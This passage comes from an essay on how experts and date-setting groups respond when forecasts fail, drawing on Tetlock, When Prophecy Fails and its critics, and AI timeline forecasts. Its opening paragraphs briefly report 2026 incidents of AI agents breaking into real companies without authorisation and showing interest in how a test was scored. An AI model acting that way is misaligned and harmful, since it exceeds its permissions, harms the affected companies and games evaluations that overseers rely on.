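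Someone who expects danger without early signs may hold that the behaviour of weaker AI systems reveals nothing about what stronger ones will do. If so, she cannot cite incidents involving weaker systems as support for her forecast. She may change her mind and accept them as evidence, but then she must also count long periods without incidents in future against her forecast.

People who expect developers to correct problems as they arise can also explain what happened. The agents were powerful enough to cause harm but too weak to prevent their developers from stopping them, as Barnett and colleagues predicted for the middle of the range. The agents' apparent interest in how a test was scored resembles the reward-seeking that researchers have known about since the bicycle experiment. Barnett and colleagues also wrote that the most plausible future risks are those with direct precedents in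 existing systems. By that standard, unauthorised break-ins are now among the most plausible risks.

The September incident counts against gradual correction because it came after OpenAI had already made corrections, but one repeat is weak evidence, since a first set of repairs often misses something. The case for gradual correction will be much stronger if such incidents become rarer per task as agents grow more capable, and much weaker if they become more frequent or more serious despite each round of repairs. A raw count would be misleading because companies are running more agents and watching them more closely.

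The calculations about quiet years also depend on what people agreed to count as a serious accident. These break-ins mean 2026 was not a quiet year if an unauthorised break-in at a real company is enough, but they do not count if an accident has to kill someone. A forecaster who did not choose a definition before July can now choose the one that favours her forecast.

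## How experts explain forecasts that have not come true

Choosing a definition after the event is one of many ways to rescue a forecast. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied others since the 1980s, among people who analyse world politics for a living. He began after watching political advisers react to the rise of Mikhail Gorbachev and the collapse of the Soviet Union, which neither left nor right had foreseen. Tetlock writes in *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (2007) that liberals had been sure Ronald Reagan was a dangerous idiot and conservatives that the Soviet Union was permanent. He says both sides explained their mistakes in bizarre ways and learned nothing from them.

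### Who took part and what they predicted

Tetlock's main study ran for almost twenty years and became a book, *Expert Political Judgment*, in 2005. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, writes that the experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. Experts rated each outcome from 0 to 10, and the ratings had to add up to 10.

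The experts did better than Berkeley undergraduates but barely better than someone who gave every outcome the same chance. Journalists often summarised this as experts losing to chimps throwing darts. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) rejects that summary but confirms that specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields.

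An expert's style of thinking predicted accuracy better than experience or field did. Tetlock borrowed two terms from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, calling experts "hedgehogs" if they applied one big idea to everything and "foxes" if they combined many smaller ideas and doubted grand theories. Foxes were more accurate, and hedgehogs had a higher "need for closure", a tendency to seize on an explanation quickly and stick to it.

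### How far they changed their minds

Tetlock also tested whether experts changed their minds as much as Bayes' rule required. Before the outcome, each expert estimated how likely her reading of the situation was to be right, how likely the outcome was if it was right, and how likely the outcome was if the main rival reading was right. These three numbers determine how confident she should be in her reading afterwards, and Tetlock compared that figure with the confidence she reported.

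According to LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's book, foxes made 59% of the change in belief that Bayes' rule prescribed when their forecasts were wrong and 60% when they were right. Hedgehogs made 19% of the prescribed change when they were wrong, and some even became more confident, but they made 80% when they were right. Foxes therefore underreacted about equally in both cases, while hedgehogs underreacted much more when they were wrong.

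An invented example shows how much this difference matters over time. Suppose an expert is 75% confident in her view of a country. If her view is right, an event has an 80% chance of happening, and if the rival view is right, it has a 30% chance. If the event doesn't happen, her confidence should fall to 46%. At the average rates above, a fox's would fall to 58% and a hedgehog's only to 70%. The table shows how confidence changes after two such forecasts, when the first succeeds and the second fails.

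| | At the start | After the success | After the failure that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 75% | 89% | 70% |
| Fox | 75% | 83% | 69% |
| Hedgehog | 75% | 86% | 82% |

Together, the two results count slightly against the hedgehog's view, but she ends up more confident than she began. The fox underreacts to both results, and because these errors nearly cancel out, she finishes very close to the right answer. A hedgehog who expects AGI soon could similarly grow more confident over several years of mixed news, and so could one who expects AI to stall.

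Tetlock's results may not fully apply to AI forecasters. His experts took part anonymously and had little incentive to be accurate. Researchers found very little overconfidence in a later forecasting tournament with public scoring, so forecasters' behaviour may depend on whether they are scored publicly. Forecasters who publish their probabilities and revisions are under more pressure to be accurate than Tetlock's experts were, although a group that shares a forecast may also press its members not to abandon it.

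### Five defences

Experts whose forecasts failed usually had a reason why the failure did not count against them. LeCompte lists seven such defences. Two of them, that politics is hopelessly unpredictable and that the forecaster was unlucky, could excuse any failure. The other five are more specific.

The off-on-timing defence is that the event will still happen, only later. When Tetlock asked whether Quebec would leave Canada, experts who wrongly predicted that it would could still say that the separatists would win eventually. The defence works only while the event remains possible, so experts who had expected white minority rule to survive in South Africa could hardly use it after the 1994 election. Forecasters of AGI or of an AI catastrophe can use it for decades, because no date rules out the event happening later. A sceptic who said that AI would never do something cannot use it once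 AI has done it, and is more likely to argue that the achievement was not genuine.

Other experts said they had been almost right. In 1988 some had predicted that the Soviet Communist Party would become more authoritarian over the next five years. They later pointed out that hardliners had attempted a coup in 1991 and nearly succeeded. A near miss can be real evidence, but experts claimed it selectively. Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that almost nobody argued that rivals should get the same credit. When Tetlock tried giving partial credit for near misses, it helped hedgehogs more than foxes because hedgehogs had more misses. But only implausibly large credits closed the gap in accuracy between the two groups.

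The effect of counting near misses also depends on which ones the scorer chooses. Tetlock and Karvetski studied forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons. Their advantage grew when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, and disappeared when they rescored them as if a nuclear war had occurred.

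A third defence is that an outside shock upset the forecast. Experts on South Africa came close to this when they said that white rule would have continued without two exceptional leaders, F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela, whose influence no theory of the country's institutions could have predicted. But an unconditional forecast should already allow for shocks. If someone gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2030, the other 20% has to cover wars, chip shortages and anything else that might delay it. A shock would explain why AGI did not arrive by then, but it would not show that 80% was reasonable.

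Some experts instead said that the conditions for their forecast had never been met. For example, an economist who expected rapid market reforms to revive Russia in the 1990s could say that Russia had never fully carried them out. Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedeghogs* (2011) reports a stronger version of this argument from the economist John Cochrane. He thought nobody could do well at the unconditional forecasts Tetlock had studied, but hedgehogs excel at conditional ones, such as how a large stimulus would change GDP. If so, Tetlock's scores understate what hedgehogs know. But a forecaster can fairly appeal only to a condition she stated in advance. Lifland and colleagues stated such a condition when they wrote that their dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

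Finally, some experts admitted the error but said it was the right mistake to make. During the Cold War, an analyst who had overestimated the Soviet threat could say that underestimating it would have been far worse. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) take this concern seriously. They distinguish forecasters who try to be right often with few false alarms from writers such as Nassim Taleb, who would accept many false alarms to warn of a systemic disaster. They consider the two aims complementary.

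The right-mistake defence can justify a precaution but not an inflated probability. If a disaster would cost 100 times as much as preventing it, prevention is worthwhile at any probability above 1%, so a forecaster who believes the chance is 5% can honestly recommend it. If she says 60% to get people's attention and nothing happens, the high stakes do not justify her having overstated her estimate.

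### The experiments on close calls

In 1998 Tetlock published a set of studies on "close-call counterfactuals", which are claims about what almost happened. He tested whether experts judged such claims differently when the claims threatened their theories than when the claims helped excuse a failed forecast.

Some experts in international relations believe that states always band together against any country that becomes too powerful, which implies that Hitler was bound to lose. Tetlock first gave these experts alternative histories that challenged this belief. In one, Göring kept bombing British airbases and radar stations, and Germany won the Battle of Britain. In another, the German army exploited local resentment of Stalin, and the Soviet Union collapsed. The experts rated whether the initial change was possible, whether it would have led to the stated result, and whether that result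 would have changed world history much.

Experts who were committed to the theory were more sceptical on all three points. They least often denied that the change was possible, and most often argued that it would not have mattered in the long run because other forces would soon have returned events to their actual course. This argument protects a theory well, since no single event can contradict it.

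Tetlock measured experts' need for closure by asking them to rate eight statements, such as "I dislike questions that can be answered in many different ways", on a nine-point scale. He also asked them whether the twentieth century had to be as violent as it was. Two raters who did not know the hypotheses scored each answer from 1 to 7 for how well it combined conflicting causes, and their scores agreed closely, with a coefficient of 0.85. Experts with a high need for closure tended to give simpler answers, so Tetlock combined the two measures.

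Experts who scored high on need for closure were the most likely to reject alternative histories that threatened their theories. They were also the most likely to say that their own failed forecasts had almost come true, so they saw history as a matter of luck only when it contradicted them. Experts who had initially been more confident also used more defences. Those who strongly defended a failed forecast tended to stay confident in it, while those who did not became less confident.

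The experts with a high need for closure may still have been right about history. If states really do always unite against a rising power, sceptical replies to the alternative histories were correct. Tetlock likewise accepts that each defence of a failed forecast is logically possible and sometimes true. But it is suspicious that the same experts set a higher standard for near misses that hurt their views than for those that helped.

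Imagining alternatives can reduce this bias, but it creates another. In later experiments, Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow asked experts to consider how the Cuban missile crisis could have ended differently. The experts then thought war had remained possible for longer. Those with a low need for closure changed their minds the most, sometimes too much. LeCompte reports that when foxes thought through several scenarios in detail, the probabilities they gave could add up to well over 100%. A fox who reads many vivid stories about how AI might develop could easily make the same mistake.

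### When a defence is legitimate

Each defence is sometimes true, so readers need a way to tell when a forecaster is entitled to use it. Three tests help, particularly with the claim that only the timing was wrong.

It matters whether the forecaster stated her uncertainty about timing beforehand. Suppose she gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, a 45% chance of arriving later, and a 5% chance of never arriving. If 2027 ends without AGI, she can still be 90% sure that it will come. If she had instead given it a 90% chance by 2027, 5% later and 5% never, she should now be only 50% sure. Both forecasts gave AGI a 95% chance of arriving eventually, but the second gave only a 5% chance of it arriving after 2027. The forecast also has to be in writing, because the experts Tetlock studied remembered their own predictions as more accurate than they were and their rivals' as less accurate.

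Another test is whether the reasoning behind the forecast also produced other predictions that came true. This resembles a criterion from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, who argued in 1970 that scientists don't and shouldn't abandon a theory at its first failure. They work within a "research programme", which has a hard core of central claims and a protective belt of assumptions that they can adjust. Lakatos called a programme progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which succeed, and degenerating if they only explain failures after the event. He accused Marxists of running a degenerating programme because they explained afterwards why revolution had not come first to the most industrialised countries.

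Astronomy provides an example of each. In the 1840s Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet should be. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune within one degree of that position. Mercury was also off course, so Le Verrier proposed another unknown planet, Vulcan. Astronomers searched for decades without finding it, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity. Both proposals began as excuses for a failed prediction, but the first was legitimate because it gave astronomers a place to look and they found a planet there.

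An AI forecaster who says "right, but early" should likewise be able to name something else she predicted by the same reasoning that people with other views did not expect. But Lakatos set no deadline. A degenerating programme can recover, which led his critic Paul Feyerabend to object that nobody can use the criterion to decide when to give up. To make that decision harder to postpone, Tetlock and Karvetski's study proposes "Lakatosian scorecards" for holding rival schools to bets they agreed on in advance.

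The remaining test is whether the revision lowers the forecaster's confidence in anything. A forecaster who moves a date five years later but keeps the same confidence in her theory, her method and her next date has treated the failure as uninformative. This can be right if she expected a miss, but not if she was confident. *Superforecasting on Epistemic Bait and Switch* recounts how the political scientist Robert Jervis studied the mistaken American judgment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. He concluded that the judgment was both reasonable and wrong, but he also found errors that analysts could have corrected, and correcting them would have made the assessments less certain. An honest defence of a failed forecast often concludes that the forecast was reasonable but that the forecaster should have been less sure of it.

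### Three statements about AI

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote on X, "Things seem to be going somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario." He does well on the timing test because his group disclosed a median later than 2027 when it published the scenario. He also passes the confidence test because he moved his median later by much more time than had passed.

His statement did less well on the test of other predictions, because the group's own early grading found that AI research had sped up far less than the scenario predicted. METR's report on Anthropic has since strengthened his defence on this test, though it did not show that the scenario's later events would follow.

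Yudkowsky told the *Guardian* in February 2024 that humanity's remaining time looked "more like five years than 50 years", and added that it "could be two years, could be 10." By February 2026, two years had passed without a catastrophe. He had clearly said that the timing was uncertain, so this does not make his forecast wrong. But "could be" gives no probability, so nobody can calculate how much those two years should have lowered his confidence.

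On the test of other predictions, the break-ins of 2026 fit Yudkowsky's reasoning, but they also fit the views of many researchers who do not expect extinction. The confidence test will matter more later. If he still says "five years" in 2029, he will need to explain why his estimate has not shortened as time passed. If he says it in 2034, after the longest timeline he gave has run out, he should also be less confident in the reasoning behind it.

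The sceptic Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022 that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He said a system trained on text, even a "GPT-5000", was "never gonna learn about this". By 2023 chatbots were answering such questions correctly. LeCun cannot explain this by saying he was unsure about timing, because he said "never" and applied it to systems of any power. His claim was about systems that learn from text, so he could fairly exclude models that also learned from images, but not those that had learned only from text.

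LeCun's broader reasoning was that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. Robots have lagged behind chatbots, as this reasoning suggests, but roboticists had known for decades that physical skills are harder to automate than many intellectual ones, so the prediction was not new. A defender might say that chatbots repeat descriptions of moving tables without understanding them. For that reply to pass Lakatos's test, the defender has to name a task that such systems will fail at because they lack understanding. To pass the confidence test, the defender has to admit that text contains more about the physical world than LeCun thought, and be less sure the next time someone says that a system trained on text will never learn something.

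## What happens to groups when a predicted date passes

The experts in Tetlock's main study answered anonymously, so admitting a mistake did little harm to their public reputations. Members of a group built around a forecast may lose friends, a sense of purpose and perhaps a job if they admit it was wrong. For decades, the standard account of how such groups react came from a study of a small circle near Chicago that expected a flood on 21 December 1954. Three psychologists reported that when no flood came, the believers kept their beliefs and recruited harder. The psychologists' own notes have since given good reason to doubt that report.

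### The flood of 1954

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, describes the followers of Dorothy Martin, a housewife who believed that beings from other planets sent her messages. She said a flood would devastate North America and flying saucers would pick up the believers beforehand. Her most important followers were Lillian Laughead and her husband Charles, a physician who lost his job at Michigan State University for promoting the prophecy. The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group by pretending to believe.

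On the night of 20 December, Martin's followers gathered at her house and waited as one deadline after another passed. Early the next morning she announced that they had spread so much light that God had cancelled the flood. Members who had been turning most reporters away now contacted the newspapers themselves. On Christmas Eve they sang carols and hoped the saucers would still come.

Festinger explained their behaviour by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with one another or with what they have done. A man who gave up his job because he expected a flood can't undo the sacrifice, and he can see that the streets are dry. Abandoning the belief would end the conflict, but it would also make the sacrifice pointless. Instead, he can accept an explanation for the failure and try to persuade others, since every convert makes the belief look more reasonable.

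Festinger and colleagues expected this only when five conditions were met. The believer had to be deeply convinced, have taken steps that were hard to reverse, and have the support of other believers. The belief had to be specific enough for events to refute it, and the refutation had to be so plain that the believer recognised it.

### What the researchers' notes show

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compared the book with Festinger's newly unsealed papers and with UFO magazines of the time. The book's argument requires the group to have recruited little before the flood date, because otherwise there was no later increase to explain. Festinger and colleagues mentioned only a brief effort in August and September, but Kelly found much more. In April, Martin wrote down messages from her aliens telling her to spread the news. Charles Laughead sent an announcement to more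 than fifty editors and publishers. According to the book, apparently none printed it, but the magazine *Roundhouse* did in September and ran a sequel in October. Three days before the flood was due, Riecken, Festinger's coauthor, wrote that newspaper publicity had led to "a great deal of proselytizing".

The book also treats similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December a cemetery-plot salesman visited Martin's house, and she and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to him. On 18 December she explained it to an Air Force sergeant for more than an hour and a half. Festinger and colleagues placed the first visit in a period of minimal recruiting, but used the second to show how much energy the group was putting into recruiting.

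That leaves the calls to newspapers as the main evidence of a change. Kelly suggests that members had been too busy preparing for their journey to talk to a hostile press, and that afterwards they wanted to give their side of a story reporters had mocked. An observer who visited on Christmas Day saw no recruiting.

The researchers also affected the beliefs they were studying. They and their observers made up about a third of the group, according to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*. One observer, Liz Williams, claimed to have dreamt that a shining man rescued her from a flood. Martin took her arrival and another observer's as independent confirmation of the prophecy. Members revered Riecken as "Brother Henry", and he thought he could have taken over the movement if he had brought it a message.

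Riecken, Martin's most revered follower, had the most influence on the night the saucers did not come. When Martin offered a first explanation, he called it "pretty dense" and walked out. Charles Laughead followed him. Riecken said he had doubts and asked for help, and Laughead replied with a speech about how much he had given up, saying "I can't afford to doubt". Festinger and colleagues took the speech as a clear case of dissonance. Riecken then went back inside and said his doubts were gone. Festinger noted that Martin "brightened up fantastically" and began to write the message about the cancelled flood. We can't know what she would have written if Riecken had stayed doubtful.

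The group broke up within weeks. Festinger and colleagues blamed outside pressure, since Martin had fled under threat of being committed to a mental hospital and the Laugheads were fighting for custody of their children. But Martin soon backed away from the prophecy. In 1955 she told a UFO magazine that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically", and Charles Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been picked up instead. Within two years she was saying that nobody could know the hour of a cataclysm. Her later followers compiled 24 books of her teachings, and none defends the 1954 prediction.

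Kelly calls this a recantation, which is a little too strong. Martin and the Laugheads went on believing in aliens and psychic messages, and Kelly found no record that either of the Laugheads formally gave up the prophecy. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that their commitment to UFOs deepened after the failure and that Kelly should have paid more attention to this. *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (Melton, 1985) opens with a message dated 1985 from "Mrs. Keech", the book's pseudonym for Martin. Thirty years after the failed prophecy, she still warned of great winds, fires and floods, but no longer gave a date.

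Kelly also believes that Festinger and colleagues knew their central claims were false. Their notes do show that they knew about recruiting that they left out of the book. It is harder to tell whether they meant to deceive or saw what their theory had led them to expect.

### Does the theory of dissonance survive?

Dissonance theory can be true even if its most famous example is not. In QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), the psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones point out that thousands of later experiments have tested the theory in other ways. They add that Festinger never claimed that disappointed believers always become more convinced or stay that way. In one experiment they cite, Christians read an article suggesting that Jesus was not the son of God. Those who accepted the article as genuine came to believe more strongly that he was. The result fits the theory,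 but the readers decided for themselves whether to accept the article, so those who did may have differed from the others from the start.

The largest test of dissonance so far used a different method. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, recruited 4,898 people through 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Some participants wrote an essay supporting a position they opposed, such as higher tuition fees at their own university. Researchers reminded part of this group that writing was voluntary and instructed the rest to do it. A third group wrote about something neutral. People who only followed instructions have an excuse for what they wrote, so according to the theory they should feel less conflict and change their views less.

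Both the volunteers and the people given no choice moved towards the position they had argued for, compared with people who wrote the neutral essay. The difference between the two groups was small and not significant. Writing the essay therefore seems to change people's views, though perhaps only because they find some of their own arguments persuasive. The 1983 experiment on which Vaidis and colleagues based their test had reported a very large effect of choice, but it had only ten people in each group.

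Critics replied that participants who were merely told to write still reported a moderate sense of choice, so they may have felt dissonance too. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) answered in *When Replication Fails* that such participants had felt even freer in nine earlier studies, which researchers had counted as support for the theory. Other critics reanalysed the data and found that people who felt freer changed their views more. Dissonance theory predicts this, but it could also happen because people with strong opinions feel less free to argue against them and are harder to persuade. The Harmon-Joneses also object that only one of the two experiments in the 1983 paper worked, but that is a reason to doubt the original effect as well as the new test.

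Sleegers and colleagues tested only one method, so they do not claim to have disproved dissonance. But they warn that the theory allows so many ways of reducing discomfort that its supporters can explain almost any result. Barnett and colleagues make a similar complaint about forecasts of AI catastrophe. A student who has spent a few minutes arguing for higher fees also has much less at stake than a believer who has given up a career, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a group will behave after its date has passed.

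### Other groups that set a date

Other researchers have looked for the pattern that Festinger and colleagues described. Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden studied an American Pentecostal group that expected a nuclear disaster in 1960, and Robert Balch and colleagues studied a small Bahá'í sect that expected one in 1980. Joseph Zygmunt examined the repeated predictions of the Jehovah's Witnesses, and Richard Singelenberg studied how Dutch Witnesses reacted when the world did not end in 1975. Melton added the followers of the English prophet Joanna Southcott, who expected her to give birth to a holy child in 1814, when she was 64, and the Universal Link, a loose international network that expected Christ to reveal himself through "nuclear evolution" by Christmas 1967.

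| Group | Approximate size | What it expected | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin's followers, 1954 | 30 | A flood, and rescue by saucers | A few days of publicity, then the group broke up |
| Pentecostal group, 1960 | 135 | Nuclear disaster, for which members spent 42 days in shelters | No effort to recruit |
| Bahá'í sect, 1980 | probably under 200 | Nuclear war on 29 April | Fewer members, with less conviction and enthusiasm |
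| Jehovah's Witnesses, several dates from 1878 to 1925 | tens of thousands by 1925 | The end of the present age | Less recruiting after failures, but the movement survived |
| Jehovah's Witnesses, 1975 | 2 million worldwide | The end of the present world | Recruiting suffered in the Netherlands, but the movement survived |
| Southcott's followers, 1814 | thousands | The birth of a holy child | Most stayed |
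| Universal Link, 1967 | unknown | A visible atomic event | No noticeable rise in recruiting |
| Millerites, 1844 | 50,000 or more | The return of Christ on 22 October | Most left, but new churches grew from those who stayed |

None of the later cases shows the surge in recruiting that made *When Prophecy Fails* famous, and in several of them recruiting fell. The evidence on belief is mixed. Hardyck and Braden reported that members of the Pentecostal group left their shelters with their faith intact, having decided that God had been testing them, but Kelly describes the same study as finding neither lasting conviction nor recruiting. In the Bahá'í sect, conviction weakened and membership fell.

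Groups that keep going need to explain what happened. According to Melton's summary, Zygmunt found that a group may say that it got the date wrong, that some outside force interfered, or that the prophecy came true at least in part. Melton thinks groups usually settle on the last explanation in the long term, normally through "spiritualization", in which believers decide that the predicted event happened but was invisible. For example, a year after the Universal Link's date passed, one of its members reported a great release of cosmic energy that people could feel but did not understand.

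Southcott showed signs of pregnancy, which several doctors confirmed, but the signs faded and she died a few weeks later without giving birth. Her follower George Turner explained that the child had gone straight from the womb to heaven. He then predicted that it would return in 1820, and lost his credibility when it did not. His successor, John Wroe, said that the child would return after a period of testing of indefinite length, so no date could refute the new prediction.

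An AI forecaster could similarly claim that AGI had arrived on time but most people had failed to recognise it. That would be fair only if the system met the definition of AGI she gave beforehand.

### Whether groups usually survive

Melton concluded that times of testing "tend to strengthen, not destroy, religious groups". He argued that outsiders see a group's prediction as its central belief, while members also share a worldview, rituals and friendships that can outlast a missed date. Dawson (1999) reviewed seventeen further studies of at least twelve groups and found mixed results. He agreed with Festinger and colleagues that many groups survive, but criticised their explanation of why.

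*Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (Kelly, 2025) argues that this literature suffers from survivorship bias. Scholars often study failed prophecies long afterwards, when groups that still exist are much easier to find than groups that have vanished. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 groups set dates that pass, and 20 of the groups survive. If scholars eventually notice 18 of the 20 survivors but only 12 of the 80 that collapsed, survivors will make up 60% of the cases they study, even though only 20% of all the groups survived.

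Even among the groups that scholars did study, Kelly finds that the most common outcome was that the group ended. Melton had cited five as examples of survival, but Kelly reports that two of them fell apart immediately, one lost many members, and nobody can verify what became of another. Dawson had counted a Canadian group as a survivor although his own source acknowledged that it no longer existed. Melton and Dawson also both counted Martin's group as a survivor.

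These corrections badly weaken the claim that groups usually survive a failed date, but they do not show that failed dates destroy groups. Local flying-saucer clubs in the 1950s often lasted only a few months, though most had not predicted a flood. Martin's group might therefore have broken up by the summer of 1955 even without the failed prediction. Measuring the effect of a failed date would require comparing groups that set dates with similar groups that did not.

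The answer also depends on what counts as survival. The Millerites followed William Miller, an American farmer and preacher who had calculated the date of Christ's return from the Bible. Most of them left after the date passed, but a lasting church grew out of those who remained. Festinger and colleagues wrote that the movement had virtually disappeared by the spring of 1845. Melton objected that there were several million Millerites in his own day, by which he meant the Adventists. The largest Adventist church descends from a minority who decided that Christ had begun a new stage of his work in heaven on the appointed day. When that minority formally organised as the Seventh-day Adventist Church in 1863, it had about 3,500 members, a small fraction of Miller's following.

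Kelly also argues that groups do better after a failed prediction if it rested on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, than if it rested on one leader's revelations. This fits the cases above, since Miller's followers could return to the Bible to look for his mistake, while Martin's followers had to rely on her for an explanation. If Kelly's argument is correct, a group's survival depends partly on how much material its members can reinterpret, which has little to do with whether their beliefs are true.

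### Evaporative cooling

In a 2007 essay, *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, Yudkowsky offered another explanation of why a group might seem more extreme after a failure. Physicists can cool a gas by letting its fastest atoms escape, which lowers the average energy of those left behind. Similarly, he suggested, a shock drives out a group's moderates, who had been restraining the others. The remaining members are more fanatical on average, even if none of them has become more so.

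In a hypothetical group of 100 people, everyone becomes less confident after the predicted date passes, and anyone whose confidence falls below 50% leaves.

| Members | Confidence before the date | Confidence afterwards | Leave or stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 30% | Leave |
| 40 | 80% | 65% | Stay |
| 20 | 95% | 90% | Stay |

Before the date, the group's 100 members have an average confidence of 71%. Afterwards, the 60 who remain average 73%. Anyone who surveyed the group before and after would conclude that the failure had slightly strengthened its belief, although all 100 had lost confidence and their average had fallen to 56%.

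Cognitive dissonance should therefore make individual believers more certain, whereas evaporative cooling should change who remains in the group. To tell the two apart, researchers must measure each person's confidence before and after the date, and follow up those who left. The first measurement is possible, since economists tested how seriously followers of the preacher Harold Camping took his 2011 date before it passed.

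Yudkowsky relied on *When Prophecy Fails* and on cults' reputation for coming back stronger, so Kelly's findings weaken his case too. The first half of his mechanism, in which less committed members leave, holds up fairly well. The book describes several such people who drifted away during the waiting, including one who went out for a drink with her boyfriend and never returned. But the second half requires a committed core that lasts and grows more extreme, and Martin's core broke up. The Bahá'í sect also lost members, yet Balch and colleagues found that conviction in the group fell. In the table's terms, those who stayed must have lost enough confidence to outweigh the rise in average conviction caused by the departures.

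The Adventists may be a better example of evaporative cooling, since a devoted minority did outlast a large and less committed following. But that minority succeeded by giving up setting dates, which doesn't suggest it was growing more reckless. Evaporative cooling is still possible wherever doubters leave first, but these cases give little reason to think it normally follows a missed date.

### What carries over to AI forecasters

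No published study appears to have followed an AI forecasting community through a missed date and measured its members' beliefs before and after. Claims about how such communities will behave therefore rest on evidence from religious groups, laboratory experiments, or the forecasters' public statements.

The comparison with religious groups fails at several points. Martin was sure of a single day, whereas most serious AI forecasters spread their probability over many years. Festinger's theory applies only when a belief is specific enough to refute and the believer recognises the refutation. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 is not refuted if it hasn't arrived by then, so the theory makes no clear prediction about her. It applies much better to Victor Taelin, who offered to bet heavily on AGI by the end of 2025.

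Forecasters who publish their dates have also behaved differently from the groups in the table. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later in 2025, which a group that responded to disappointing news only by growing more certain would not have done. Working together has not made the two men agree, either. This evidence comes from one group's published record rather than a controlled study, and groups that publish careful records are probably better than average at changing their minds.

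AI forecasters also see new outside evidence every month, whereas the Witnesses had little to consult between their dates except their own calculations. An AI forecaster may therefore have good reasons to keep a belief after a date has passed. But having so much evidence also makes it easier to rationalise. In most months, some results encourage people who expect AGI soon and others encourage people who expect progress to stall, and members of either group can share the ones they like.

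Other conditions apply better to AI forecasting. Many people who forecast an AI catastrophe have changed careers because of it, and many of their friends and colleagues agree with them. Lifland has acknowledged that the people around him influenced his timelines. People whose living depends on rapid progress, such as the founders of AI companies, are at least as committed. Prominent sceptics could also lose their reputation and audience by changing sides.

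The surest lesson is that a group's apparent confidence depends partly on who joins and who leaves. Someone who stops believing that AGI is near may leave AI safety for other work, and a sceptic who comes to believe it may stop writing for sceptical readers. Either group could then appear to hold firm through years of contrary evidence because the people who changed their minds are no longer in it. A fast-growing field can also become more confident simply by attracting people who were already convinced. A survey of current members cannot separate these effects from real changes of mind. Researchers would have to survey the same people each year, including those who had left the field.

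Increased publicity after a missed date would also be weak evidence of dissonance. Festinger and colleagues saw believers calling newspapers and interpreted this as a new urge to recruit, partly because the researchers had played down the group's earlier recruiting. AI forecasters may also speak out more after a date passes, but this might be because reporters have started asking or because the forecasters think the danger is now closer. To show that the missed date caused the increase, a critic would need to know how often they spoke out beforehand.

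## When it is reasonable to persist without confirmation

Someone may continue work based on a forecast after its date has passed because she can't bear to have been wrong, or because the work is still the best use of her time. These look much the same from outside. To tell them apart, an observer needs to know how much longer she should expect to wait and what else she could be doing.

### Experiments on waiting

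In *Time-interval statistics adaptively modulate decision makers' willingness to wait for delayed outcomes* (2011), McGuire and Kable tested 40 people in a New Jersey shopping mall. Each person had ten minutes at a laptop. When a yellow light came on, they could wait until it went out and earn 15 cents, or give up at any moment, take 1 cent and try again with a new light. A two-second pause followed either choice.

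Half the participants faced even delays, which were equally likely to be any length up to 12 seconds. The others faced mixed delays, half of which were shorter than 3.6 seconds, but a quarter were longer than 15.9 seconds and some lasted almost 90.

With even delays, the longer someone has waited, the less time she can expect to keep waiting. After eight seconds, she will get her money within four more, and in two on average. With mixed delays, a long wait suggests that the delay is one of the very long ones. At the start, she has a 50% chance of being paid within 3.6 seconds. If she hasn't been paid by then, she has a 50% chance of being paid within the next 12.3 seconds. The table shows what three policies would earn on average over the ten minutes, calculated with McGuire and Kable's formula.

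| Policy | Even delays | Mixed delays |
|---|---|---|
| Give up at once every time | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Give up after two seconds | $5.20 | $11.40 |
| Never give up | $11.25 | $6.00 |

Nobody told the participants which delays they faced, but they began to adjust within about a minute. Over the first 11 seconds of a delay, the typical person with even delays was willing to wait 9.7 seconds, while the typical person with mixed delays was willing to wait 3.3 seconds. Median earnings were $10.69 for people with even delays, which was close to the maximum, and $7.29 for those with mixed delays, partly because some of them kept waiting when they should have moved on.

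Chen, Fulford and McGuire (2022), in *Test-retest reliability of task-based measures of voluntary persistence*, found a weaker adjustment in a larger online experiment, which put 141 people through both kinds of delay. The best policy was to wait the full 12 seconds in one setting and to give up after 2.3 seconds in the other. In the first session, people were typically willing to wait 7.5 and 5.9 seconds, so they adjusted in the right direction but not far enough. Those who waited longest tended to do so again three weeks later, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.57 in the two settings. How long someone sticks with a forecast may therefore depend as much on temperament as on evidence.

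McGuire and Kable (2012), in *Decision makers calibrate behavioral persistence on the basis of time-interval experience*, point out that starting to wait for something and then giving up can be the best course for someone who doesn't know how long the delay will be. It is the most profitable policy when some delays are short and others long, though people often see it as weakness. Likewise, a researcher who moved into AI safety in 2016 and moves out in 2026 may have made the right decision both times.

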